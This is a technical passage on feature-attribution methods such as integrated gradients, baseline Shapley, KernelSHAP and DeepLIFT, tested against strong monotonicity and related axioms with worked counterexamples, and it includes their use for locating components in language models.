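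The same reasoning applies to baseline Shapley when the software samples feature orders instead of using all of them. In each order, the feature's contribution is the integral of the model's slope with respect to that feature as the feature moves from its baseline value to its input value, so the weights again have one sign. Averaging over the same sampled orders for both models therefore preserves the ranking exactly.

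Sampling feature orders separately for each model can break monotonicity in the estimated scores. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), x₁ contributes 1 if it comes second and 0 if it comes first. Its exact score is 0.5 in this model and 0.6 in 1.2x₁x₂. If we draw 100 orders for each model separately, the first estimate exceeds the second about one time in ten. If both models use the same orders and x₁ comes second in a share s of them, the estimates are s and 1.2s, so the first can't exceed the second.

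Regression-based estimates lack this protection. KernelSHAP, the best-known, samples sets of features and records the model's output for each set with the other features absent. It then fits one number per feature so that the sum for each set is as close as possible to the change in output from the baseline, while forcing all the numbers to add up to the full change. The fit gives the exact Shapley values if it uses every possible set and the right weighting, but with only a sample of sets it can violate strong monotonicity, even when both models use the same sets.

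Suppose there are three features, the input is (1, 1, 1), the baseline is (0, 0, 0), and the sample contains only the sets {2} and {3}. The fit gives x₂ and x₃ the outputs of their own sets and gives x₁ the rest of the full output. For the model x₂x₃, the two sets both have output 0 and the full output is 1, so x₁ scores 1 although the model does not depend on it. For the model 0.1x₁, which is steeper in x₁, x₁ scores only 0.1. The exact scores are 0 and 0.1. A sampled order would compare outputs with and without x₁ while holding the other features fixed, so the product x₂x₃ would cancel. The regression makes no such comparison, so part of the joint effect of the other features is credited to x₁.

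A common remedy is to sample in pairs. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, show that pairing each set with its complement makes the regression exact if the model has no interactions among more than two features and the sample determines a unique fit. For such a model, sampling by orders is exact with just one order and its reverse. In the example above, adding the sets {1, 3} and {1, 2} gives x₁ its correct score of 0.

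Pairing doesn't remove the errors caused by interactions among three features. Take x₂x₃x₄ with four features, all equal to 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, and suppose the sample consists of {2}, {3}, {4} and their complements. The regression fits each pair best when the single feature scores 1/2, so the three scores total 3/2. Since all four scores must sum to 1, x₁, which the model ignores, gets −1/2. Paired orders would give it exactly 0. Mayer and Wüthrich also prefer paired orders, but for a different formal reason, which is that the paired regression lacks a property they call additive recovery.

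Larger samples shrink these errors. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that the regression's error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of sampled sets. In an example with four features, their formula accurately predicted the size of the error when at least 256 sets were sampled. But *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) notes that regression-based methods don't give unbiased estimates for each feature, and that attempts to fix this have generally made the estimates much more variable.

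If the scores come from separate samples or from a regression, the experimenter should allow for the error in both scores. *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (2022) restates several Shapley axioms so that they must hold within a tolerance, with a chosen probability. For strong monotonicity, the matching rule is to flag a fall only if it exceeds the sum of the two scores' error margins. In the √x example, the hinge lowered the score by 0.017, so margins of 0.01 on each score, which total 0.02, would be too wide to establish a failure.

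### Certifying that the slope is never negative

A fall in the score counts against the method only if the starting model never decreases in the feature. If the output falls as the feature rises, increasing the slope can correctly shrink the score, as in the earlier change from −5x to −x. You can rule this out with a line of calculus for a hand-written function such as √x, but a trained network takes more work to check.

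Sampling cannot prove that a network satisfies the condition everywhere, because the slope could be negative between the sampled points. A single point with a negative slope does prove a violation. Alif and Afrin (2026) show in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* that if N random points from the domain show no violation, then with 95 percent confidence violations occupy at most about 3/N of its volume, or 0.15 percent for 2,000 points.

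Slopes in a region of tiny volume can still affect an attribution. Integrated gradients uses only the slopes along a line, which has zero volume when there are two or more features, so random points from the domain will almost never land on it. A model could therefore pass a large random test and still have negative slopes at many of the points that determine the score.

Alif and Afrin found that such leftover violations are common. They trained small networks on six tasks, including credit rating and predicting reoffending, in a setting where several institutions train one model without pooling their data. Each task came with rules about direction, such as that a larger loan must not improve a credit rating. Without constraints, the networks broke at least one rule on 7 to 87 percent of the input domain, depending on the task. The researchers then penalised slopes with the wrong sign, as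 well as violations they found by searching during training. This reduced violations to at most 0.19 percent of the domain's volume in every network, with 95 percent confidence for each. Yet a targeted search still found violations for 63 percent of the rules it examined in these networks. The slopes at these violations were between −0.10 and −0.19 log-odds per standard deviation of the feature, with signs set so that a negative slope breaks the rule.

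They also warn against testing monotonicity by drawing random pairs of records and counting how often the one with the higher feature value gets the lower prediction. This count doesn't measure monotonicity, because the records also differ in their other features. A proper check changes one feature and holds the others fixed. For example, the function x₁ + 100x₂ always rises with x₁, but if the two features are independent and vary over similar ranges, the result of nearly every comparison depends on x₂, and the count is close to one half of the pairs. On one income dataset, a network that the researchers had built to be monotone and an unconstrained one both had a rate of 0.291.

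Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone in a feature is co-NP-complete. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) had already established this for a more general kind of monotonicity rule. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but a polynomial-time algorithm that settled the question for every network would imply that P = NP.

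Wurm's proof turns a logical formula into a network g(z) with outputs between 0 and 1. If no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, g is 0 everywhere; otherwise it reaches 1 somewhere. Now add a feature t between 0 and 1, and consider

ReLU(g(z) − t).

If g is always 0, this output is always 0, so it never falls as t rises. If g is positive at some z, the output there falls from g(z) at t = 0 to 0. Checking monotonicity in t therefore determines whether the formula has a solution. This is a worst-case result, and particular networks can still be easy to certify. The problem is as hard as certifying that small changes to an input can't change a network's prediction, so tools for certifying that can also check monotonicity.

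One such technique computes bounds on the slope over a whole region. Consider

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between −1 and 3.

Each ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, so the slope of f lies between 2·0 − 1 = −1 and 2·1 − 0 = 2. These bounds don't settle whether f ever falls, because they allow the second ReLU to be active while the first is not, which never happens. Splitting the domain at 0.5 gives tighter bounds. Below 0.5, the second ReLU is flat, so the slope of f is between 0 and 2. Above 0.5, the first ReLU has slope 1, so the slope of f is between 1 and 2. Together, these bounds prove that f never falls.

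Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues extend this idea to larger networks and to many activation functions besides ReLU in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025). They developed their method to certify functions that keep robots and vehicles within safe limits. By the chain rule, a network's gradient is a product of matrices, one per layer. They bound this product layer by layer with linear functions of the input, which give tighter bounds than fixed intervals, and split any region where the bounds are still too loose. For strong monotonicity, it is enough that the lower bound on ∂f/∂xᵢ is at least zero in every region.

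Bounds may remain inconclusive on ordinary networks, even small ones. Alif and Afrin used simpler interval bounds with splitting on networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 64 units, with a limit of 30 seconds per rule. They could not certify any rule for any unconstrained or penalised network, but for the best penalised networks they proved monotonicity on about a quarter of the domain on average. They note that tighter bounds or more computing time might do better.

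The more reliable route is to build a network that can't decrease in the feature. If all the weights from the feature to the output are non-negative and no activation function decreases, the slope is non-negative, because the chain rule makes it a sum of products of non-negative numbers. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, call this hard monotonicity, and call the kind that comes from penalties soft monotonicity. Penalties usually apply only to the training data, so they don't guarantee monotonicity elsewhere. Alif and Afrin certified every rule for their hard monotonic networks, which were about as accurate as the unconstrained ones.

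A network with non-negative weights and only ordinary ReLUs would be a poor starting model for the hinge experiment, because it can represent only convex functions, whose slope never falls. In the example with x equal to 1, 2 or 3, every convex function gets a score of at most 0, and adding any hinge lowers that score or leaves it unchanged. The score's magnitude therefore never falls, so the experiment would not reveal the failure for any convex starting model, just as it did not for x².

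Sartor and colleagues solve this by alternating ReLU with its reflection, −ReLU(−s), which rises up to 0 and is then flat. They prove that three hidden layers with non-negative weights can then match any non-decreasing function, including concave ones such as √x, at any finite set of points. Alif and Afrin mix convex, concave and S-shaped activation functions within each layer. They also leave the first-layer weights of unconstrained features free, which suits the hinge experiment because the starting model must be monotone only in the feature under test.

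The same tools can compare two separately trained networks. We need to certify that neither f₁ nor f₂ − f₁ ever decreases as the feature increases. The difference is itself a network, which runs both models side by side and subtracts their outputs. If the method uses the model only in the box between the baseline and the input, we need to certify only that box.

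## Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients put to the test

Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients both satisfy strong monotonicity as Sundararajan and Najmi state it. To prove this, take two models with ∂f₂/∂xᵢ ≥ ∂f₁/∂xᵢ ≥ 0 at every point of the domain. The input x is one of those points, so for gradient-times-input

| aᵢ(f₂) | = |xᵢ| · ∂f₂/∂xᵢ(x) ≥ |xᵢ| · ∂f₁/∂xᵢ(x) = | aᵢ(f₁) |.

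Integrated gradients uses the points z(α) = x' + α(x − x') on the line from the baseline to the input. The inequality between the slopes holds at each of them, so it also holds for their averages:

| aᵢ(f₂) | = |xᵢ − x'ᵢ| · ∫₀¹ ∂f₂/∂xᵢ(z(α)) dα ≥ |xᵢ − x'ᵢ| · ∫₀¹ ∂f₁/∂xᵢ(z(α)) dα = | aᵢ(f₁) |.

The second proof assumes that the domain contains the whole line and that both models use the same single baseline. Averaging over several baselines can break the result.

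Both proofs also need the derivatives to exist where the method uses them. This matters more for gradient-times-input, which uses them at only one point. If the input lies on a kink, the score can depend on how the programmer writes the function.

Both methods do fail some requirements that are easy to mistake for strong monotonicity.

### Saturation

The best-known objection to gradient-times-input is *saturation*. If an output rises with a feature and then levels off, the slope at the input can be close to zero even though the feature has made a large difference to the output.

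Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 2, and an update changes the model from 0.25x to 1 − ReLU(1 − x), a function that Sundararajan and colleagues use to illustrate the problem. The new model rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. The feature's contribution to the output doubles from 0.5 to 1, but its gradient-times-input score falls from 2 · 0.25 = 0.5 to 2 · 0 = 0, so gradient-times-input fails consistency. Integrated gradients gives 0.5 and 1, as any complete method must when there is only one feature.

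This pair doesn't violate strong monotonicity, because the slope rises from 0.25 to 1 below x = 1 but falls from 0.25 to 0 above it. No saturating model can provide a counterexample, because if f₂ is flat at the input and the condition holds, f₁ must be flat there too, and both scores are 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues reject gradient-times-input because it breaks a rule they call sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. A method can satisfy strong monotonicity and still break this rule by giving a score of 0 to the only feature that changed.

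The curve doesn't have to be completely flat. The function 1 − e^(−5x), for example, rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. Its gradient-times-input score at x = 1 is therefore 0.034, while the line 0.5x scores 0.5 despite rising about half as much. The condition fails again because the curve is steeper than the line only up to x = 0.46.

Saturation also occurs in large trained networks. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes an image classifier that correctly labeled a photograph as a fireboat with probability 0.999961. The gradient-times-input scores of all the pixels added up to only 0.000046, and the highest-scoring pixels were in an irrelevant area below a bridge. When the researchers darkened the photograph in stages, the prediction changed mainly at low brightness and was nearly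 flat above about 20 percent of the original brightness. Gradients of the darkened images highlighted the boat and its jets of water. Integrated gradients with a black baseline averages the gradients over all levels of brightness.

### Which output the scores explain

The fireboat scores were for a probability, which levels off near 1, so scores for another output of the same network could have looked quite different.

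Suppose a classifier's log-odds are x, and an update changes them to 3x. The slope triples at every point, so the condition of strong monotonicity holds. At x = 4, the gradient-times-input score rises from 4 to 12.

Now suppose the scores explain the probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the log-odds. At x = 4 the probability is 0.982 before the update and 0.999994 after it, so the new curve is much flatter there. The score falls from about 0.071 to 0.00007. This isn't a violation either, because the new probability curve is steeper than the old one only for x between −0.83 and 0.83.

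Explaining the log-probability of the correct answer instead, as is common for language models, doesn't help, because it also levels off as the model becomes confident. In this example, the update makes the log-probability steeper only below x = 0.69. The table gives the scores at x = 4, with a baseline of 0 for integrated gradients.

| Output | Gradient-times-input, before to after | Integrated gradients, before to after |
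|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 4 to 12 | 4 to 12 |
| Probability | 0.071 to 0.00007 | 0.482 to 0.500 |
| Log-probability | 0.072 to 0.00007 | 0.675 to 0.693 |

Integrated gradients rises in every row because the line from 0 to 4 includes the steep part of each curve. With a baseline of 1, the integrated gradients score for the probability falls from 0.251 to 0.047, because the old probability rises from 0.731 to 0.982 between x = 1 and x = 4, while the new one is already 0.953 at x = 1 and has little room to rise. An auditor who sees this drop could wrongly conclude that the update made the feature less important to the classifier.

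The choice of output can reverse the order of scores that strong monotonicity requires. Let x range from 0 to 1, and suppose one model's probability of default is 0.90 + 0.05x and another's is 0.40 + 0.10x. The second model's probability rises twice as steeply. But the same change in probability produces a larger change in log-odds near 0 or 1, so the first model's log-odds are steeper at every point. With baseline 0 and input 1, integrated gradients gives 0.05 and 0.10 for the probabilities, but 0.75 and 0.41 for the log-odds. Both orders are correct because probability and log-odds are different measures of the effect of x. Anyone reporting the scores should say which output the scores explain and use the same output for both models.

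Sundararajan and colleagues define the output as a number between 0 and 1, while Sarpong and Commey use a class's score before softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities. This score doesn't level off when the probability does, but its attributions can change even when the predictions don't, because adding the same amount to every class's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, if two classes have scores x and 0, where x is the feature's value, adding 2x to both triples the feature's attribution for the first class.

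The difference between the two scores avoids this problem because it is x in both cases. With only two classes, this difference is the log-odds. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the important parts of language models, uses the difference between the scores of two possible answers. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that no measure is perfect and that the choice of measure helps define the task.

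### Saturation inside language models

Researchers also use both methods to find out which internal components of a language model produced its answer. The features are then activations, the numbers that neurons and other components compute for a given text. The baseline is often the activation for a contrasting text. For example, the original text might be "The parents", which the model should continue with "are", and the contrasting text "The parent", which it should continue with "is".

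Activation patching, the most direct test, replaces one component's activation with its value for the contrasting text and measures how the output changes. This requires a separate run of the model for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient. It is gradient-times-input with xᵢ − x'ᵢ in place of xᵢ, so the proof of strong monotonicity still applies.

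Saturation affects these estimates too. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) points out that a fully activated neuron can have a gradient near zero even if it is critical to the output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives a similar warning about any component whose gradient is near zero for the original text. Both therefore use a version of integrated gradients that averages the gradient along the path between the two texts.

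McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, measured how large the errors can be. McCann replaced each component's activation with its average, which served as the baseline, and measured the effect on the model's loss (its prediction error). In a small network trained on sequences of nested brackets, the correlation between attribution patching and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 over five training runs. For integrated gradients, it was above 0.9995 in every run. In Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, the correlation was 0.05 for attribution patching and 0.98 for integrated gradients, and attribution patching underestimated the effects by a factor of ten to a hundred.

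The Pythia correlations come from only six components, the model's layers. The success of integrated gradients is also less impressive than it looks, because McCann changed one component at a time. Completeness then guarantees that the score equals the measured effect apart from numerical error, as the paper acknowledges. The poor result for attribution patching is more informative because the set-up did not guarantee it.

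Much of the path in integrated gradients can also lie in flat regions. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined a connection between two components of GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The gradient was close to zero on the first and last fifths of the path. Flat stretches don't distort an exact average of the gradients along the path, because the output barely changes there. But the test used only five steps, so few of them fell where the gradient was larger.

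One proposed path adapts to the model and avoids flat regions. Components selected using this path reproduced the full model's behaviour up to 17.7 percent better than those selected by earlier gradient methods. However, the proof for integrated gradients doesn't cover an adaptive path, because the method would then evaluate two models at different points.

Large gradients can also cause trouble. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) finds that integrated gradients works poorly on language models when the baseline is all zeros. Points near that baseline don't resemble real text, and the gradients there are so large that they dominate the average. By contrast, *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to choose which parts of the input to steer a model's behaviour with, finds integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it compares. The two papers had different purposes, so their results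 don't settle which method is better in general. Neither result affects the proof, since unrealistic points count equally for both models.

Newer methods outperform both gradient-times-input and integrated gradients on benchmarks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a singular or plural verb. They replaced the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations when computing gradients. This method needed one backward pass (the computation that produces the gradients), while their version of integrated gradients needed ten. The new method did better in almost all settings, and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

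Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead trained a ranking of components by rewarding rankings whose top components preserve the model's answer. Their method scored 5.6 on the public leaderboard of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, where the next best entry scored 1.95. In their own tests, it also beat gradient-times-input and integrated gradients on the benchmark's main measure. Integrated gradients sometimes scored slightly better on a second measure, which rewards small sets of components. These benchmarks test how well a method ranks the components of one model, so they provide no evidence about strong monotonicity.

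Strong monotonicity is also harder to apply to activations than to ordinary inputs, because it assumes that the feature has the same value in both models, and two language models usually compute different activations for the same text. Suppose an update changes a component's activation from 2 to 1 and the slope from 0.5 to 0.8. With a baseline of 0 and a constant slope within each model, the component's score falls from 1 to 0.8 even though the slope has increased. This doesn't violate the axiom, because the activation has changed too.

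Separately trained models may not have matching features. McCann finds that they represent the same information in coordinates that differ by what appears to be a random rotation, so the tenth coordinate in one model need not correspond to the tenth in another. The axiom is easier to apply when an update changes only the later layers, because the activations in earlier layers stay the same.

### Where integrated gradients fails

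Integrated gradients avoids the inconsistency caused by saturation in a single feature, but it can still be inconsistent when features interact. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0), the input is (1, 1), and the model changes from x₁·x₂ to 1.2·x₁·x₂³. Adding x₁ contributes nothing to either model when x₂ is absent, but contributes 1 to the first and 1.2 to the second when x₂ is present, so consistency requires its score not to fall. On the line from baseline to input, the slope in x₁ is α for the first model and 1.2α³ for the second. Averaging these slopes gives the score of x₁, which falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

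Strong monotonicity doesn't apply to this pair. The slopes in x₁ are x₂ and 1.2x₂³, so the second model is steeper only when x₂ is above about 0.91. Baseline Shapley uses only the cases where x₂ is 0 or 1, so its score for x₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

The lower score may still be reasonable. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ gets a quarter of 1.2 and x₂ three quarters. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend this rule with a more extreme example, x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ at (2, 2). Integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the output, while baseline Shapley gives each feature half. They consider the equal split naive, since x₁ enters the product a hundred times and x₂ only once. Anyone who agrees with them has a reason to reject consistency here.

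*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) notes that integrated gradients gives every feature a score of zero if the whole line from the baseline to the input lies in a flat region. The output is then the same at both ends, so the zeros satisfy completeness. But a feature may still have had an effect that another feature cancelled.

For example, suppose the baseline and input stay the same, but the model changes from 0.4·x₁·(1 − x₂) to ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5). The contribution of x₁ rises from 0.4 to 0.5 when x₂ is absent and is 0 in both models when x₂ is present. But integrated gradients lowers the score of x₁ from 0.2 to 0, because the new model is flat along the line from the baseline to the input, where x₁ and x₂ are equal. The new model is flat wherever x₁ is less than x₂ + 0.5, so the condition of strong monotonicity fails again.

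Another requirement compares the slopes only at the input. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the model changes from x to x³/2. The slope at the input rises from 1 to 1.5, but the integrated gradients score falls from 1 to 0.5, as does the feature's contribution. Strong monotonicity doesn't apply because the slope of x³/2 is 1.5x², which is less than 1 below x = 0.82. Gradient-times-input always satisfies the requirement, and here its score rises from 1 to 1.5. The pair is therefore another counterexample to the consistency of gradient-times-input, this time because the score is too high for the curve that is steeper at the input.

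Some people would prefer the score to depend on the slope near the input. In the discussion below Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post that recommends integrated gradients for activations, one commenter argues that the slope at the baseline shouldn't matter and that completeness isn't worth having. A reply defends completeness as a way to keep scores on a meaningful scale. The slope at the input is more useful for predicting the effect of a small further change, but it can't account for the difference between the input and the baseline.

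Integrated gradients also fails demand monotonicity, which compares two inputs to the same model. Consider

f = x₁·x₂/(x₁ + x₂),

with f = 0 at the baseline (0, 0). This is the formula for the combined resistance of two electrical resistors in parallel, and it never falls when either resistance rises. Its slope in x₁ is x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)², which is constant along any line from the baseline. The score for x₁ is therefore

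x₁·x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)².

Integrated gradients gives the first resistor a score of 1/4 at (1, 1) and 3/16 at (3, 1). Its score falls even though tripling its resistance raises the combined resistance from 1/2 to 3/4. The second resistor's score rises from 1/4 to 9/16, because the smaller resistance now limits the total more. Gradient-times-input gives the same scores, since the slope at the input equals the average slope on the line, so both methods fail demand monotonicity. Baseline Shapley raises the first resistor's score from 1/4 to 3/8. Strong monotonicity does not apply to this change, because the model stays the same.

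The minimum of two features is a more extreme example. Sundararajan and colleagues note that for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to x₁, the smaller feature. If x₁ rises to 4, the output rises to 3, but x₂ is now the smaller feature and receives all the credit, so the score for x₁ falls from 1 to 0. This is sensible if the score is meant to identify the limiting feature, but confusing if people expect a higher value to receive more credit.

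The table below also includes the per-unit version of strong monotonicity, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove for integrated gradients. Baseline Shapley also satisfies it, because its score per unit is an average of slopes at points between the baseline and the input. Gradient-times-input satisfies it when the baseline is zero, since the score per unit is then the slope at the input, but can violate it with another baseline. For example, if the baseline is 3, the input is 1 and the model changes from x to 2x, the score rises from 1 to 2. The input minus the baseline is −2, so the score per unit falls from −0.5 to −1.

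| Requirement | Gradient-times-input | Integrated gradients with one fixed baseline | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong monotonicity | Satisfies | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Per-unit version | Satisfies if the baseline is zero | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Consistency | Fails: 0.25x to 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | Fails: x₁·x₂ to 1.2·x₁·x₂³ | Satisfies |
| Slopes compared only at the input | Satisfies | Fails: x to x³/2 | Fails: x to x³/2 |
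| Demand monotonicity | Fails: x₁·x₂/(x₁ + x₂) | Fails: x₁·x₂/(x₁ + x₂) | Satisfies |

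## Methods that fail the exact requirement

Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley satisfy strong monotonicity when they compare the input with one fixed baseline. Often no single baseline is an obvious choice, so people average the scores over many baselines from a dataset. The averaged score can violate strong monotonicity even though the score for each baseline satisfies it.

### Averages over many baselines

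Sundararajan and Najmi show this with two features, x and y. The data are six equally likely points, which combine x = 1, 2 or 3 with y = 1 or 2. The input is (2, 2), and the model changes from √x + y to x + y. Because x is at least 1 throughout the domain, the new model is steeper in x at every point. But the score of x falls from about 0.032 to 0.

Both models add a function of x to a function of y, so the score of x against any single baseline is the change in the function of x.

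| Baseline value of x | Score of x in √x + y | Score of x in x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.414 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.318 | −1 |
| Average | 0.032 | 0 |

For each baseline, the score's magnitude rises or stays the same. The average falls because positive and negative scores cancel, and in the steeper model they cancel completely.

The slopes have the same weights as in the hinge experiment, 1/3 between 1 and 2 and −1/3 between 2 and 3, so the average fails the weight test. Other data give the same pattern. For a function of one feature, the weight at a point below the input is the share of baselines below that point, and the weight at a point above the input is minus the share of baselines above that point.

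If all the baselines lie on one side of the input, the weights all have the same sign and the failure does not occur. With the same six data points, an input with x = 3 has no baseline above it, and the score of x rises from 0.350 to 1. An input with x = 1 has no baseline below it, and the score also grows in magnitude, from −0.382 to −1.

The guarantee requires only the feature being scored to be on one side of its baselines. But a lender that wants it for every feature would have to discard most of its baseline records. If an applicant is at the median of ten independent features and the lender picks a side for each, only about one record in 1,024 will be on the chosen side for all ten. It is easier to keep all the baselines and report two numbers per feature, one for the baselines below the input and one for those above. In the example, these numbers go from 0.138 to 0.333 and from −0.106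 to −0.333, so both grow in magnitude.

A score of 0 is correct as a comparison with the average case, because the input's value of x is exactly average and so does not move the linear model's prediction. The score misleads only readers who take it to mean that the model hardly uses x.

Averaging the magnitudes of a feature's scores over a whole dataset, a common measure of overall importance, avoids the problem in this example. Over the six points, the average magnitude for x rises from 0.255 to 0.667. This measure also avoids the problem for any model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, as long as the baselines and the explained cases are the same records. A feature's signed scores then sum to zero over the data, so their average magnitude depends only on the total of the positive scores. In a model that never decreases in the feature, the positive scores belong to the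 records with the highest values of that feature. Making the model steeper raises the average output for those records at least as much as the overall average, so the total cannot fall.

### Three methods with the same flaw

Sundararajan and Najmi present their example as a failure of conditional Shapley, but random-baseline Shapley fails on it too. Conditional Shapley uses the expected output given the known features. Random-baseline Shapley uses the average output when values from the data replace the unknown features. These quantities are equal here because the two features are independent, so both methods give the same scores.

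*Expected gradients*, the average of integrated gradients over baselines from the data, also gives 0.032 and 0. For a sum of separate functions, integrated gradients and baseline Shapley agree at every baseline, so their averages agree too. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) lists axioms that expected gradients satisfies, including linearity and a version of completeness in which the scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output at the baselines. Another of these axioms requires non-negative scores if the output never falls on the way from any baseline to the input. The example doesn't meet that condition, because moving x from a baseline of 3 down to the input's 2 lowers the output.

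There are good reasons to average over baselines. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of 0. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this is a problem if the network is identifying a blackbird. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) found that a black baseline also gave dark pixels little credit in a small image classifier. Using 1,000 random training images as baselines gave those pixels a more sensible share.

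A simpler remedy is to average the scores from a black baseline and a white one, but every grey pixel then lies between the two baselines. Suppose a pixel's brightness x runs from 0 to 1, the input is 0.5, and the model changes from 2x − x² to 2x. The new model is steeper at every point above 0, but the average score falls from 0.25 to 0.

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, tested how well integrated gradients picks out the regions that people had marked in images. Their measure is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. On photographs, the result rose from 0.655 with a black baseline to 0.667 when averaged over a black and a white baseline, and to 0.689 when averaged over two random baselines. On retinal scans, it fell from 0.833 to 0.824 and 0.791, respectively. Averaging over baselines can help or hurt in locating the marked regions,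 and this test does not cover comparisons between models.

The choice of background data also affects which features can fail the requirement. Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained a mortality prediction for a 74-year-old man, comparing him first with the general population and then with older men only. The second comparison, which answers a more useful medical question, made physical activity more important and removed the effect of sex. But a group of similar people will usually include some who are more active than he is and some who are less, so his activity score could fall even if the model responded more steeply to activity.

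Conditional Shapley does worse when features are correlated. In the earlier example with two normal features and a correlation of 0.8, it gave x₁ a score of 0.4 for a model that outputs only x₂. If the model changes to 0.1x₁, its slope in x₁ rises from 0 to 0.1, but the score for x₁ drops to 0.06. Random-baseline Shapley gives x₁ a score of 0 for the first model and 0.1 for the second.

Sparse data cause another failure. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if none of the input's feature values occurs elsewhere in the training data, any one of them identifies the record. The first feature revealed then gets the whole change in output, so averaging over orders gives every feature an equal score. This is the equal split that penalised the efficient manager in the cost-sharing example. Treating nearby values as matches reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how close two values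 must be to count as a match.

### Scores that depend on how a network is written

Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed as a fast approximation, computes SHAP values for the small components of a network and combines them layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi apply it to x₁·x₂·x₃, with every feature equal to 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, Deep SHAP assigns half the output to x₃ and half to the product x₁·x₂, then splits the product's half equally between x₁ and x₂, so the scores are (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). If the network multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, the scores are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/3.

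The function is the same in both cases. If the features range from 0 to 1, its slopes are never negative, so strong monotonicity requires x₁ to have the same score both times. The score of x₁ can even fall when the model responds to x₁ more steeply. If the network changes from x₁·(x₂·x₃) to 1.5·(x₁·x₂)·x₃, it falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee extend the method to chains of separate models, such as a bank's model that takes a credit bureau's score as an input. Suppose the bank's model gives the bureau's score an attribution of s, and that score differs from its baseline by d. The bureau attributes d to its own features, and the method multiplies each of those attributions by s/d. Two small decision trees reproduce the problem. If the bureau's tree outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and the bank's tree outputs 1 when that score and x₃ are both 1, the attributions are again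 (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). Swapping x₁ and x₃ between the trees would raise the attribution of x₁ from 1/4 to 1/2 without changing any decision.

With this method, neither institution has to reveal its model, and in tests it ran about ten times faster than the model-agnostic alternatives. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes Deep SHAP's scores as biased estimates of random-baseline Shapley values. The bias comes from the layer-by-layer rule, so using more baselines will not remove it.

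DeepLIFT, the method that Deep SHAP builds on, also passes credit back through a network. At each unit it compares the change in the unit's output with the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues test it on two networks:

- A = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )
- B = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The networks always have the same output. When x₁ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal, and when x₁ is below 1, both outputs are 0. The output is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (3, 1). DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for network A and (2, −1) for network B.

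In network A, the value inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises only from 0 to 1, so each feature's score is half the change it makes to that value. x₁ changes the value by 3 and x₂ by −1, which gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5. In network B, the value and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so the scores equal the full changes, which are 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

The output never falls as x₁ rises, so x₁'s score should be the same in both networks. If an update replaces network B with 1.2 times network A, the model becomes 20 percent steeper in x₁ wherever it responds to x₁, but x₁'s score falls from 2 to 1.8. The networks have the same architecture and differ only in where the constant −1 appears, so retraining could turn one into the other.

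The chain rule holds for ratios of finite changes along a single chain of functions, because the intermediate changes cancel. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the rule not holding for ratios of finite changes, but the formula they give follows a single chain. The problem arises when a unit combines several features, because the outer ReLU's ratio then depends on how all of them have changed together and on any constant added before the ReLU.

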